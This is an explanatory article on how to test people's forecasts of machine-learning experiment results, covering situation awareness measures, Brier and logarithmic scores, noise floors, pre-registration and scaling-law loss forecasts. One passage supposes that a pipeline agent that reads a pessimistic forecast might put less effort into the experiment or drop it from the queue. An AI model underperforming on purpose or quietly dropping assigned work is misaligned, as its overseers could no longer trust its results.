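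Wickens and colleagues say that people usually underestimate variability, but participants in some of their own experiments judged it almost correctly or overestimated it. People who watched a sequence of nine lines overestimated the variation in the lines' angles by 50 per cent. Wickens and colleagues think memory may explain the difference, since the participants who predicted paths had to remember many earlier paths.

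A supervisor can know the average score for runs like run 7 without knowing how much the scores vary. She might correctly expect an average of 62 per cent but still be surprised by a 60, because she underestimates how much the seed matters. She might then look for a cause that doesn't exist. Asking only for her best guess won't reveal this gap in her knowledge, so the tester should also ask how likely the score is to fall within a given range.

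### Reviews that combine the three levels

Twelve controllers and sixteen pilots are too few to establish how strongly projection correlates with performance. Meta-analyses cover many more studies, but their main findings are about situation awareness as a whole.

Endsley's own meta-analysis (2021) covers 243 studies. In the part on performance, she reported average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues object in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that she averaged only the correlations that were positive and at least marginally significant. A small study can pass that filter only with a large correlation. The papers Bakdash and colleagues sampled had a median of 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be included.

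Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers in this part of the meta-analysis and found 241 correlations. The filter removed more than half of them. The average correlation was 0.46 with the filter and 0.29 without it.

Endsley also scored each paper on whether its awareness measure predicted performance, giving full marks if at least one correlation was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that a study of 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of finding a significant result if the true correlation is 0.29. If the study tests three such correlations independently, the chance that at least one is significant rises to 1 − 0.59³, or 79 per cent. Papers could therefore score higher by reporting more correlations.

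These results do not separate projection from perception and comprehension. Endsley asked whether "any SA [situation awareness] measure was predictive of any performance measure in each study". A paper would get the same score whether only its questions about the present predicted performance or only its questions about the future did. The filter would also remove a result like the one in the controllers' experiment, where better answers about the present were associated with worse performance.

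In a broader meta-analysis, Bakdash and five co-authors combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Awareness therefore accounted for about 7 per cent of the variance in performance (0.26 squared). Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, and much of this variation was unexplained. Differences between the levels of awareness might account for some of it, but the researchers grouped their main results by test, such as SAGAT or SPAM, rather than by level. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies in the journal *Ergonomics*, also found a moderate positive association between awareness as a whole and task performance.

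*Measuring Situation Awareness* covers 14 systematic reviews, which drew on at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring awareness. It recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. When researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, they found a difference with SAGAT in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. With SPAM, they found one in 64 per cent of studies. However, all the evidence the paper presents for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's reviews, and the paper acknowledges that this raises a question about independence.

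The 2026 review records which levels each test has been used to measure, but it gives evidence on validity only for whole tests, so a tester cannot use its figures to judge how well projection questions work by themselves. It advises researchers not to combine scores across levels. With six questions like those in the controllers' experiment, one person could get all three about the present right and only one about the future, another could do the reverse, and both would score four out of six. Durso and colleagues would group the first person with the controllers who had 24 actions left and the second with those who had 8.

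## How to score a prediction

To score a prediction, the tester needs an answer key to compare it with. A question about the future has more than one possible key, and the tester's choice of key can decide whether the prediction counts as right or wrong.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The simplest answer key is the observed outcome. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed twenty air traffic controllers re-creations of real incidents in which another controller had let two aircraft come too close. Each re-creation began ten minutes before the error. It stopped and the screen went blank two minutes before the error and again when the error occurred. Each time, the controllers had to say, among other things, which pairs of aircraft had lost their required separation or would lose it on their current courses. The recorded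 outcome can serve as a key for the two aircraft in the incident, because the viewers could not change what happened to them. It is a poorer key for other pairs, because the original controller may have turned one of those aircraft away in time.

SAGAT scores answers to some questions about the future against an expert's judgement, which should reflect "perfect" knowledge of the situation, according to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a guide to using the method in air traffic control. *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control* (Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2000) includes a form for an expert to evaluate the SAGAT data from an experiment with ten controllers. An expert can answer immediately, and her answer can still be used if the controller then changes the outcome. But she may be wrong, and a controller who makes the same mistake will be marked correct.

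Tests of scientific judgement can also be scored against expert opinion or against results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal* that an earlier benchmark, TASTE, scores judgements about research against experts' preferences. Their benchmark has AI models choose machine-learning experiments and scores the models by the results. A model could agree with experts about which experiments look promising even if those experiments later fail.

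A third option is to score the prediction against a simulated continuation. The tester saves the state of the task when asking the question and runs it forward without the operator. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, describe a related method for control rooms, which compares operators' answers with parameter trends in the simulator. Experimenters can also script the outcome, as Endsley and colleagues did by giving every scenario one pair of aircraft that would come too close together unless the controller intervened. A simulated continuation is only as accurate as the simulator, and simulated pilots may not behave like real ones.

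The tester can continue a saved copy of a training run many times, with a different seed each time, to see how often each result occurs.

### One forecast and three verdicts

Suppose run 7 is at step 4,000 and its loss is rising, and its reference run has already finished with a validation score of 61.6 per cent. The supervisor works out that run 7 has moved on to harder texts, and gives it a 70 per cent chance of beating the reference. An expert reads all the logs, agrees with her reasoning and predicts that run 7 will beat the reference. The tester continues 20 copies of the run, each with the remaining examples in a different order, and 14 of them finish above 61.6. The original run finishes at 61.4.

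The observed outcome was no, but the expert's answer was yes. The probability estimated from the copies was 70 per cent, the same as the supervisor's forecast. Her forecast was sound, and she could not have learned at step 4,000 that this run would be among the 30 per cent where the answer was no.

The copies are the best standard for judging this one forecast, but making them requires 20 partial training runs. Because 20 is still a small sample, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. Observed outcomes require nothing extra and don't depend on anyone's opinion, and the effect of luck tends to average out over many questions. An expert's judgement is most useful when the tester can't observe the outcome or simulate it.

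Some questions may matter more than others, whichever key the tester uses. The SAGAT guide argues against treating all aircraft as equal. It cites an experiment in which controllers recalled twice as much about aircraft they were actively controlling as about others, and suggests asking experts how much weight each item deserves. Likewise, a forecast used to decide whether to stop an expensive run could count for more than one about a run that is nearly finished. The tester should set the weights before seeing any answers.

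### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty

A supervisor who is 55 per cent sure that a run will improve and one who is 99 per cent sure would both answer yes to a yes-or-no question. To tell them apart, the tester has to ask for probabilities and score those.

The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of an event and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The supervisor gave run 7 a 70 per cent chance of beating its reference. The run failed to do so, so the forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. If the run had succeeded, the forecast would have scored 0.3² = 0.09. The tester averages these scores over all the questions.

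The logarithmic score is −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is also the formula for a language model's loss on a single word. With natural logarithms, the 70 per cent forecast scores 1.20 for the failure and would have scored 0.36 for a success.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster can expect her best score only if she states the probability she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write that Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950.

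The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards a supervisor for stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The last term depends only on her belief, and the squared term is zero only when she states *q*. If she believes 70 per cent, for example, she expects a score of 0.21 for stating 70 per cent, 0.30 for stating 100 per cent and 0.25 for stating 50 per cent.

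Her expected logarithmic score is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). As *p* increases, the first term falls at a rate of *q*/*p* and the second rises at a rate of (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). These rates are equal only when *p* equals *q*, so she again does best by reporting the probability she believes.

Without the squaring, the Brier score would lose this property. If the tester used the distance between *p* and *y* instead, a supervisor who thought an outcome 70 per cent likely would have an expected error of 0.42 for reporting 70 per cent but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would do best to exaggerate.

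### Ten runs, two improvements

Suppose the agents tried ten changes, and two improved the score. Before each run, three people forecast the chance that the change would improve the score. The first said 20 per cent every time. The second said 0 per cent every time. The third said 60 per cent for each of the two changes that improved the score and 10 per cent for each of the others.

| Forecast | On the right side of 50 per cent | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Skill score |
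|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every run | 8 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0% for every run | 8 of 10 | 0.20 | infinite | −0.25 |
| 60% for the two successes, 10% for the rest | 10 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The person who was certain that every run would fail was right about eight of the ten runs. Each of his two mistakes added a full point to his total, so his average Brier score is 0.20. The person who gave every run a 20 per cent chance of success scored better, at 0.16, although she couldn't tell one run from another either.

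The skill score expresses such comparisons as a single number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it as the forecaster's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the perfect score minus the baseline's. Since a perfect Brier score is 0, the skill score here is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. With "20 per cent for every run" as the baseline forecast, the third person's skill is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75, which means her error was three-quarters lower than the baseline's.

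### Choosing a baseline

The 20 per cent baseline relies on hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand that exactly two of the ten runs would improve. A fair baseline uses only earlier results. If 40 per cent of earlier runs had improved, predicting 40 per cent for every run would have scored 0.20, and the third person's skill would have been 0.80. For weather, as Gneiting and Raftery explain, the baseline usually comes from past records, such as Seattle's temperatures on previous Fourths of July.

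A tester can also change which result scores 1. Jaffe and Sherburn rescale results so that a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human expert's attempt scores 1. This has the same form as a skill score, but with the expert's result in place of a perfect one, so a model can score above 1 by doing better than the expert.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the tester calculated a separate skill score for each run, using a 20 per cent baseline, and averaged them. The baseline's Brier score would be 0.64 for a run that improved and 0.04 for one that didn't. Dividing by the smaller number would greatly magnify errors on runs that didn't improve. A supervisor who believed a run had a 50 per cent chance of improving would then expect her best score from predicting 6 per cent.

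To avoid this, the tester can average the Brier scores and then compute a single skill score from the average. The supervisor still has some incentive to shade her forecasts, but it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. She should know that the tester will judge her by her average Brier score, so that she has no reason to think about the baseline.

### Calibration and the ability to tell runs apart

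Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. If a supervisor gives each of many runs a 60 per cent chance of improving, about 60 per cent of them should improve. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. The person who said 20 per cent every time was perfectly calibrated over those ten runs, but her forecasts would not have helped anyone choose between them.

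Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to separate these qualities. An average proper score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how much the forecasts separate runs that improve more often from those that improve less often. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, and for the ten runs it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The person who was certain of failure said 0 when the true share was 0.2, so his miscalibration is 0.04. His discrimination is 0, which makes his Brier score 0.04 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.20. The third person's miscalibration is also 0.04, but she separated the successes perfectly from the failures, so her discrimination is 0.16 and her score is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.04.

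Her miscalibration may be due to chance. She gave a 60 per cent chance of improvement to two runs, which both improved, and 10 per cent to eight runs, none of which did. If her probabilities were right and the runs were independent, this would still happen about 15 per cent of the time. A tester needs many forecasts near each probability before concluding that someone is too cautious or too confident.

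### Which score to use for rare events

The Brier and logarithmic scores disagree most about probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose a run diverges after one supervisor gave this a 2 per cent chance and another gave it 0.1 per cent. Their Brier scores are 0.96 and almost 1.00, a difference the tester would hardly notice, but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9.

In an earlier version of their paper, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) explain this in terms of decisions. A supervisor might stop a run whenever the chance of divergence exceeds some threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight. The logarithmic score weights a threshold *q* by 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), so a threshold of 1 per cent counts about 25 times as much as one of 50 per cent. The logarithmic score therefore suits questions about rare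 and serious failures.

However, one wrong answer given with complete certainty makes the average logarithmic score infinite, no matter how good the other answers were. The tester can prevent this by accepting only probabilities within a range, but its minimum has to be low enough for the events in question. A minimum of 1 per cent would be too high to distinguish 0.5 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

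Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The tester should therefore choose a score before collecting the forecasts, based on the decisions they will inform. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

### When the answer is only yes or no

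If supervisors don't have time to give probabilities and only answer yes or no, the percentage of correct answers can hide a habit of saying yes. Suppose 10 of 20 runs will improve. An optimist says yes to nine of the runs that will improve and five that won't. A pessimist says yes to five that will improve and one that won't. Both are right 14 times out of 20.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say yes. One measure of that ability, *d*′, is *z*(share of improving runs called yes) − *z*(share of other runs called yes), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The optimist scores *z*(0.9) − *z*(0.5) = 1.28 and the pessimist scores *z*(0.5) − *z*(0.1) = 1.28, so they are equally good at telling the runs apart. But the optimist says yes more readily and will waste computing time, while the pessimist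 will stop runs that would have succeeded.

Edgar and colleagues apply signal detection theory to situation awareness by testing how well people distinguish true statements about a situation from false ones. They also collect confidence ratings to compare how much people know with how much they think they know. They warn that *d*′ assumes normal distributions with similar spreads, and they generally use measures that don't.

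### Scoring a forecast number

With a SAGAT tolerance of half a point, a forecast of 62.0 is right if the run finishes at 62.5 and wrong if it finishes at 62.6. The SAGAT guide discusses a proposal to set tolerances by first testing skilled controllers, so that nobody has to be more precise than the job requires. But with any tolerance, a forecast just outside the limit gets the same score as one that is far off.

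The absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result, keeps this information. Its size depends on the units, so the tester can divide the average error by the average size of recent changes in the score. A scaled error of 1 is then about what someone would get by always predicting no change. This measure doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Because it depends on recent changes, it also makes ordinary errors look large after an unusually quiet week.

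In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how much a change to a machine-learning program would alter its score on eight tasks. Some scores were in dollars and others were on a scale from 0 to 1, so they put the changes on a common scale by dividing each one by the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task.

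For each model, they then plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones and fitted a straight line. The explained variance, *R*², shows how closely the points follow the line. The slope shows how much the predictions rise for each unit of actual change. Suppose four changes alter a score by −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and recent changes have averaged one point in size. Here is how four imaginary forecasters would do:

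| Forecaster | Predicted changes | Scaled error | *R*² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every change | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always three points too high | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicts the opposite | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Has the right trend but scattered errors | 0, −1, 0, 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |

*R*² does not reflect any error that a straight line can correct, so even the person who predicts the opposite of what happens gets a perfect *R*². The slope does not reflect scatter or constant errors. Only the scaled error reflects that the second forecaster is always off by three points, but it also places her last, even though she orders the four changes perfectly.

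Only that order matters to a supervisor who just wants to choose the best experiment. Bansal and colleagues show that, under a simple model with normal distributions, the idea a forecaster ranks highest achieves on average a fraction √*R*² of the best idea's gain over the average idea, provided the predictions are positively correlated with the results. A forecaster with an *R*² of 0.25 would get half of the possible gain on average.

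Some researchers define *R*² as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average result. This version is a skill score that penalises constant errors, so it would give the second forecaster −6.2 instead of 1. A published *R*² is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version it is.

Unlike these measures, the continuous ranked probability score shows whether a supervisor knows how uncertain she is, because it scores a set of possible results with their probabilities. It takes the average distance between those results and the actual one, then subtracts half the average distance between two results drawn at random from the forecast, so lower is better. Suppose a supervisor thinks 61, 62 and 63 are equally likely. If the run finishes at 62, she scores 0.22, while someone who predicted only 62 scores 0. If it finishes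 at 60, she scores 1.56 and the other person scores 2. For a single-number prediction, the score equals the absolute error, so the tester can compare people who gave a range with people who didn't.

### The noise floor

Suppose a change to the learning rate raises the validation score by 0.35 points on average. The agents measure this gain by comparing one run with the change to one run without it. Both scores vary with the seed, so the measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

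The true gain is then half the standard deviation of the measured gain. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 69 per cent of them will be above zero. A forecaster who knew the true gain would always predict an improvement and would still be wrong about 31 per cent of the time, an error rate called the noise floor.

The noise floor limits every score. A perfect forecaster who gave the correct probability of 69 per cent each time would have an expected Brier score of 0.21, while someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Her skill relative to that baseline would be only about 0.15, which looks low on a scale that runs to 1. If she forecast the size of the gain instead, her average absolute error would be about 0.56 points, which is larger than the gain itself.

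The tester can lower the floor by repeating each experiment. With four altered runs and four reference runs, the standard deviation of the average gain falls by half, to 0.35 points, and the perfect forecaster is right 84 per cent of the time. With 16 of each, she is right 98 per cent of the time. If repeating every experiment is impractical, the tester can repeat a few to estimate the floor and judge forecasters against it.

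Bansal and colleagues instead report how often each model predicted the right direction twice, once for all ideas and once without those that moved the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. They leave these out because the direction of such small changes may depend on how the data happened to be split. But their standard deviation measures how much results differed between ideas, not how much one idea's result would vary if someone repeated the experiment, so a quarter of it is not an estimate of the noise floor.

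Noise also lowers the slope, so a slope below 1 does not necessarily mean that a model underestimates the largest changes, which is how Bansal and colleagues interpret it. Suppose that half of the variance in measured gains comes from real differences between experiments and half from noise. A forecaster who knew every true gain would have an *R*² of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5, because the largest measured gains are partly due to luck, which her predictions would rightly leave out.

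To find out whether predictions are too large or too small, the tester should fit the line the other way, with the actual changes as a function of the predicted ones. A perfect forecaster would then have a slope of 1. This slope equals *R*² divided by the original slope, so readers can calculate it from published results. For the best model that Bansal and colleagues tested, it is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. When that model predicted a large change, the actual change was somewhat smaller on average.

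### How many questions a tester needs

Suppose a supervisor can correctly answer 60 per cent of questions with two options, and the tester wants to distinguish her from someone who guesses. By the usual standards, the test should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference (in either direction) if she is guessing, and an 80 per cent chance of finding one if her true accuracy is 60 per cent. The number of independent questions needed is about

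[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent requirement. Someone with 70 per cent accuracy would need about 47 questions, and someone with 55 per cent almost 800. When noise limits even a perfect forecaster to 69 per cent, a supervisor with real but incomplete knowledge might well score near 60 per cent.

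In the controllers' experiment, Durso and colleagues asked three questions about the future in each half-hour scenario. At that rate, a single controller would need 65 scenarios, or more than 32 hours of simulated traffic, to answer 194 questions. The twelve controllers together gave only 36 answers about the future in the SAGAT condition.

A research pipeline can supply questions faster, but they may not be independent. If the tester asks about six active runs at once and a damaged file spoils all of them, a supervisor who expected them to do well will be wrong six times for one reason. If correctness has a correlation of 0.2 among the six answers from each session, the tester needs 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times as many questions, or 388 instead of 194. Asking about unrelated runs on different days reduces this correlation.

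## How to run a forecasting test on machine-learning experiments

Once people know how an experiment turned out, they tend to feel they expected it. This hindsight bias is the main reason to collect forecasts before a result exists. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) point out in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers routinely judge how new a finding is, but usually only after learning it, when it is hard to say truthfully what they would have predicted.

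The three economists also say that journals seldom publish null results, in which a treatment has no detectable effect, but that such a result is more interesting if experts had forecast a large effect. They add that forecasts can help a team choose which experiments to run. In *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, Vivalt (2019) imagines a team that can study only one of ten policies. The team would learn little from studying a policy whose effect everyone can already predict, or one that is unlikely to be the best. People who supervise a research pipeline face the same choice, because agents can propose experiments much faster than computers can run them.

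In those cases, forecasts help people interpret or choose experiments. A test of supervisors instead uses the results to judge the forecasts. The forecasters then want a good score, so the tester needs stricter rules.

### Sampling planned experiments

The tester selects experiments from the agents' queue by a fixed rule, such as taking every third one. A tester who picks by hand will tend to choose experiments that look interesting or easy to predict, so the scores won't show how well the supervisor forecasts the experiments in her ordinary work.

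The rule should apply to experiments that nobody has run yet. Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI models' predictions on finished experiments. They drew 1,173 experiments from 120 research attempts, taking at most ten from each so that one long series could not dominate. They also removed experiments that had failed or that the coding agent had not implemented properly. A supervisor can't do that, because when she makes her forecast she doesn't know which experiments will fail.

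Bansal and colleagues controlled the mix of outcomes by telling AI models to propose equal numbers of ideas that would improve the score and ideas that would worsen it, all plausible. This provides enough successes and failures to test on. But a supervisor who knows that about 30 per cent of the agents' changes usually help would start from the wrong figure, so a tester who alters the mix should tell the forecasters.

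### Freezing the description, the code and the metric

Next, the tester saves a copy of each experiment's description and code change, and the agents must run exactly that version. Otherwise, an agent whose experiment runs out of memory might train on fewer examples at a time, and the tester would score the forecasts against an experiment the forecasters hadn't predicted.

Some descriptions are too open-ended to specify an experiment, even when saved. For example, "Add more training data" leaves the implementer to choose the data. Bansal and colleagues had two AI models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and 25 pairs were identical. The large differences came from open-ended ideas and failed implementations. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit and stopped before training finished.

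The tester can remove this ambiguity by having the agents write the code and showing it to the forecasters before they make any forecasts. A supervisor also benefits from knowing how an agent will interpret a vague instruction, but testing that requires a separate question, such as "Which data set will the agent add?" Without one, a wrong forecast could mean that she misjudged either the agent or the data.

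The tester also fixes the metric and the deadline in advance, because a metric chosen afterwards can make a failure look like a success. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post by Jessica, gives an example. A model can predict with almost 100 per cent accuracy whether a social media post will get at least ten re-posts, because so few posts do. When a model predicts the number of re-posts instead, it explains only about 35 per cent of the variance.

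People find it hard to be specific in advance. When Jessica and her colleagues asked six doctoral students to describe a machine-learning study on a form before starting it, they had to remind several students to specify their metrics and data transformations. A form for pipeline experiments should therefore have a separate box for each detail of the question, such as the measure and the deadline.

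### Collecting and locking the forecasts

Each supervisor works alone so that nobody can copy the most confident person. For each experiment, she gives a probability or a number and explains it in one sentence. The explanation helps the tester recognise a forecast that was right by luck. For example, she might correctly predict a higher score because she expects the model to train faster, when it actually trains more slowly.

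The design of the response form can change the forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three field experiments in poorer countries. Among people who answered with a slider, the average forecast was 0.21 when the slider ran from −1 to 1 standard deviations and 0.12 when it ran from −0.5 to 0.5. Only one person with the narrow slider chose its upper end, so the limit was not simply cutting off high answers. People may have taken the range as a hint about what was reasonable. Typing a number instead of using a slider made no detectable difference to the average, and neither did the choice of units or the size of the effect in a worked example. A tester who uses sliders should keep the same range throughout.

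The tester then locks the forecasts before the first run starts, by storing them with a time stamp where the forecasters can't edit them. This prevents a supervisor from revising her forecast or remembering it as better than it was. The agents shouldn't see the forecasts, because an agent that reads that an experiment will probably fail might put less effort into it or remove it from the queue.

One of Jessica's students objected that pre-registration depends on honesty, since people could run an experiment first and claim they hadn't. A pipeline can provide some protection because its logs record when each run began. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, describes all its experiments in public GitHub issues and publishes its training runs, so an outside tester could compare the dates of the issues and the runs. But anyone can also look up the results, so the tester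 has to collect forecasts before the results are public.

### Leaked results and live logs

Published results make convenient test questions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) turns earlier conference papers into 1,585 questions. Each has a research goal, two competing ideas and a label for the one that did better. But a person who has read one of the papers, or an AI model trained on it, can answer from memory.

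Planned experiments avoid this problem, but their results can still leak. The agents may have already tried a smaller version of the same change, so the tester should search the old logs for close matches and ask the forecasters what they have seen. The experiment's description may also hint at the result. Jaffe and Sherburn removed descriptions that referred to other experiments, many of which quoted earlier scores. Bansal and colleagues had models propose ideas and told them to describe only the change, not its expected effect.

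In normal work, a supervisor may well see the agents' predictions. The tester can ask her for a forecast before she sees the agents' prediction and again afterwards. The change in her forecast shows how much she relies on that prediction.

Live logs cause a similar problem. In Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the person or model choosing the experiments can read the measurements while an experiment runs. Someone who forecasts the result a third of the way through can extend the curve without knowing anything about the change being tested. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this automatically by fitting a formula to a run's early validation losses to predict the final loss.

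To test whether a supervisor can foresee the effect of a change, the tester should withhold the logs from her until the run ends. A colleague can watch for emergencies. To test how well she monitors runs, the tester should show everyone the same part of the log, and can use a formula fitted to that part as the baseline forecast.

### Failed runs and repeated runs

Bansal and colleagues left out 19 of their 288 ideas because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction. That is a small share, but if one run in five crashed, leaving out failed runs would give a supervisor no credit for foreseeing many of the outcomes. The tester can instead ask how likely the run is to finish and what it will score if it does, and then use crashes to grade the first prediction.

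If a person cancels a sampled run, the tester can continue a copy of it, as with run 7. Cancellations by the agents count as outcomes. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made an AI model think for longer between its experiments, and it often wrote down beforehand what would lead it to stop a run. If the pipeline's agents do the same, the tester can save those conditions with the code.

The tester repeats some experiments with new seeds to estimate the noise floor, and must choose them at random before any results arrive. Repeating only the experiments with surprising results would make the scores too favourable, because some of those results would turn out to be flukes and move closer to the forecasts, while results that matched the forecasts by luck would go unchecked.

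Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds, but they did not have the coding agent reimplement the ideas. Their estimate therefore excludes differences between correct implementations. A tester who has frozen the code doesn't need to measure those differences, because the forecasters already know which implementation will run.

Finally, someone who doesn't know who made each forecast scores them all, including those for runs that crashed, by the rules written down at the start. Simple baselines, such as repeating the last result, get scores too. The tester should show everyone their locked forecasts before the team discusses the results. Otherwise hindsight bias will affect the discussion, and people may think they expected a result and so have nothing to learn from it.

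### What to ask about an experiment

The same experiment can support several kinds of question, and each leaves something hidden.

| Question | Example | What a correct answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two methods wins? | Which of these two learning rates will give the higher validation score? | The difference may be too small to matter |
| Does the change help? | Will the change raise the score by at least half a point? | She may only know that most changes fail |
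| By how much? | How many points will the score rise or fall? | She may be wrong about the cause |
| What shape will the loss curve have? | What will the loss be at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000? | She may have memorised a typical curve |
| What unexpected behaviour will appear? | What might go wrong, and how likely is each problem? | She may have listed every common fault |

Asking which method will win is useful when a supervisor is choosing between two plans, but the question needs a rule for ties. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* compares ideas across a set of benchmarks, so the winning idea may do worse on some of them. A supervisor who cares about only one benchmark should ask about that one.

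Questions about the loss curve test knowledge of the training process as well as the outcome. Suppose a higher learning rate makes the loss fall faster at first but leaves it no lower at the end. A supervisor who expects this can predict a lower loss than usual at step 1,000 and the usual loss at step 10,000. If she were asked only whether the change would help, she would say no, as would someone who expected it to have no effect at all.

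Unexpected behaviour is the hardest to ask about, because a question that names it makes people expect it. The tester can begin with an open question, have two people match the answers to what happened, and only then show the forecasters a list of possible faults. An event that nobody named in answer to the open question was unexpected.

Marin had such a surprise with a 32-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that some of the test problems had leaked into the training data. Leaked problems normally raise a score, but these had a different format, and the model did badly on problems in the usual format. A supervisor might have listed contaminated data as a risk and still predicted that it would raise the score.

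### Forecasting the loss of a large training run

Large training runs need separate treatment because a formula can often predict their loss. Researchers train several small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their final losses, and extend it to a larger run. One common form is

L = c + a(C/C₀)^(−b).

C is the run's compute, the total number of calculations it uses, and C₀ is the compute of a run chosen for comparison. The floor c is the loss that remains however much compute the run uses. At C₀, the loss is a above the floor, and b determines how quickly that gap shrinks as compute increases. If c is 1.7, a is 1.0 and b is 0.15, the loss is 2.70 at C₀, 2.41 at ten times the compute and 2.20 at a hundred times.

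Anyone with a calculator can get 2.20 from this formula. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made such forecasts well known by reporting that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

More recent forecasts have also been accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the information page for one model in a series, describes a preregistered forecast that came within 0.2 per cent of the largest model's final loss. That model used 300 times as much compute as the forecast. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a curve to small runs and predicts the losses of five models trained later, with an average error of 0.26 per cent and a maximum of 0.66 per cent.

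These percentages make the forecasts look slightly better than they are, because much of the loss is the floor, which more compute can't remove. On the example curve, lowering a loss of 2.20 by 1 per cent takes about a third more compute, so an error of 1 per cent could hide a worthwhile improvement to the training method. An error of 0.2 per cent corresponds to only about 6 per cent more compute.

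### Where the curve goes wrong

Two formulas can fit the small runs almost equally well but give different predictions for the large one. Suppose the team has runs at a hundredth of C₀, a tenth of C₀ and C₀. A second curve with c = 1.9, a = 0.8 and b = 0.176 stays within 0.015 of the first at all three points. At a hundred times C₀, it predicts 2.26, compared with 2.20 for the first curve.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast goes beyond the small runs, and that uncertainty about the floor makes the forecast less certain still. It recommends testing the curve on small runs left out of the fit and repeating runs with new seeds. But these checks can't protect against a later change in the data or optimisation method, which can change the curve.

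The choice of formula also affects the accuracy of the forecast. *Skaling* (2026) predicts the losses of 112 high-compute runs from lower-compute ones. Its own formula has an average error of 0.60 per cent, compared with about 2.3 per cent for the widely used Chinchilla formula. For runs with a near-optimal balance of model size and data, Chinchilla's error rises to 3.47 per cent. On the example curve, a difference in loss of that size corresponds to about a threefold difference in compute. The comparison comes from the researchers who proposed the new formula, so an independent test would be more convincing.

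*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a curve to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicts the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. Typical errors rise from about 5 per cent on the small models to 8 per cent on the larger ones. An error of 8 per cent would be too large for many decisions about training, although the paper presents the result as a success, and some of the runs were unusually hard to predict because they repeated the same data up to 64 times.

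*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study that attributed disagreements between major scaling laws to small-scale experiments, and a 2025 survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. The successful forecasts came from teams that used one training recipe at every size, so a curve taken from another team's work may not hold.

### Asking about what the curve leaves out

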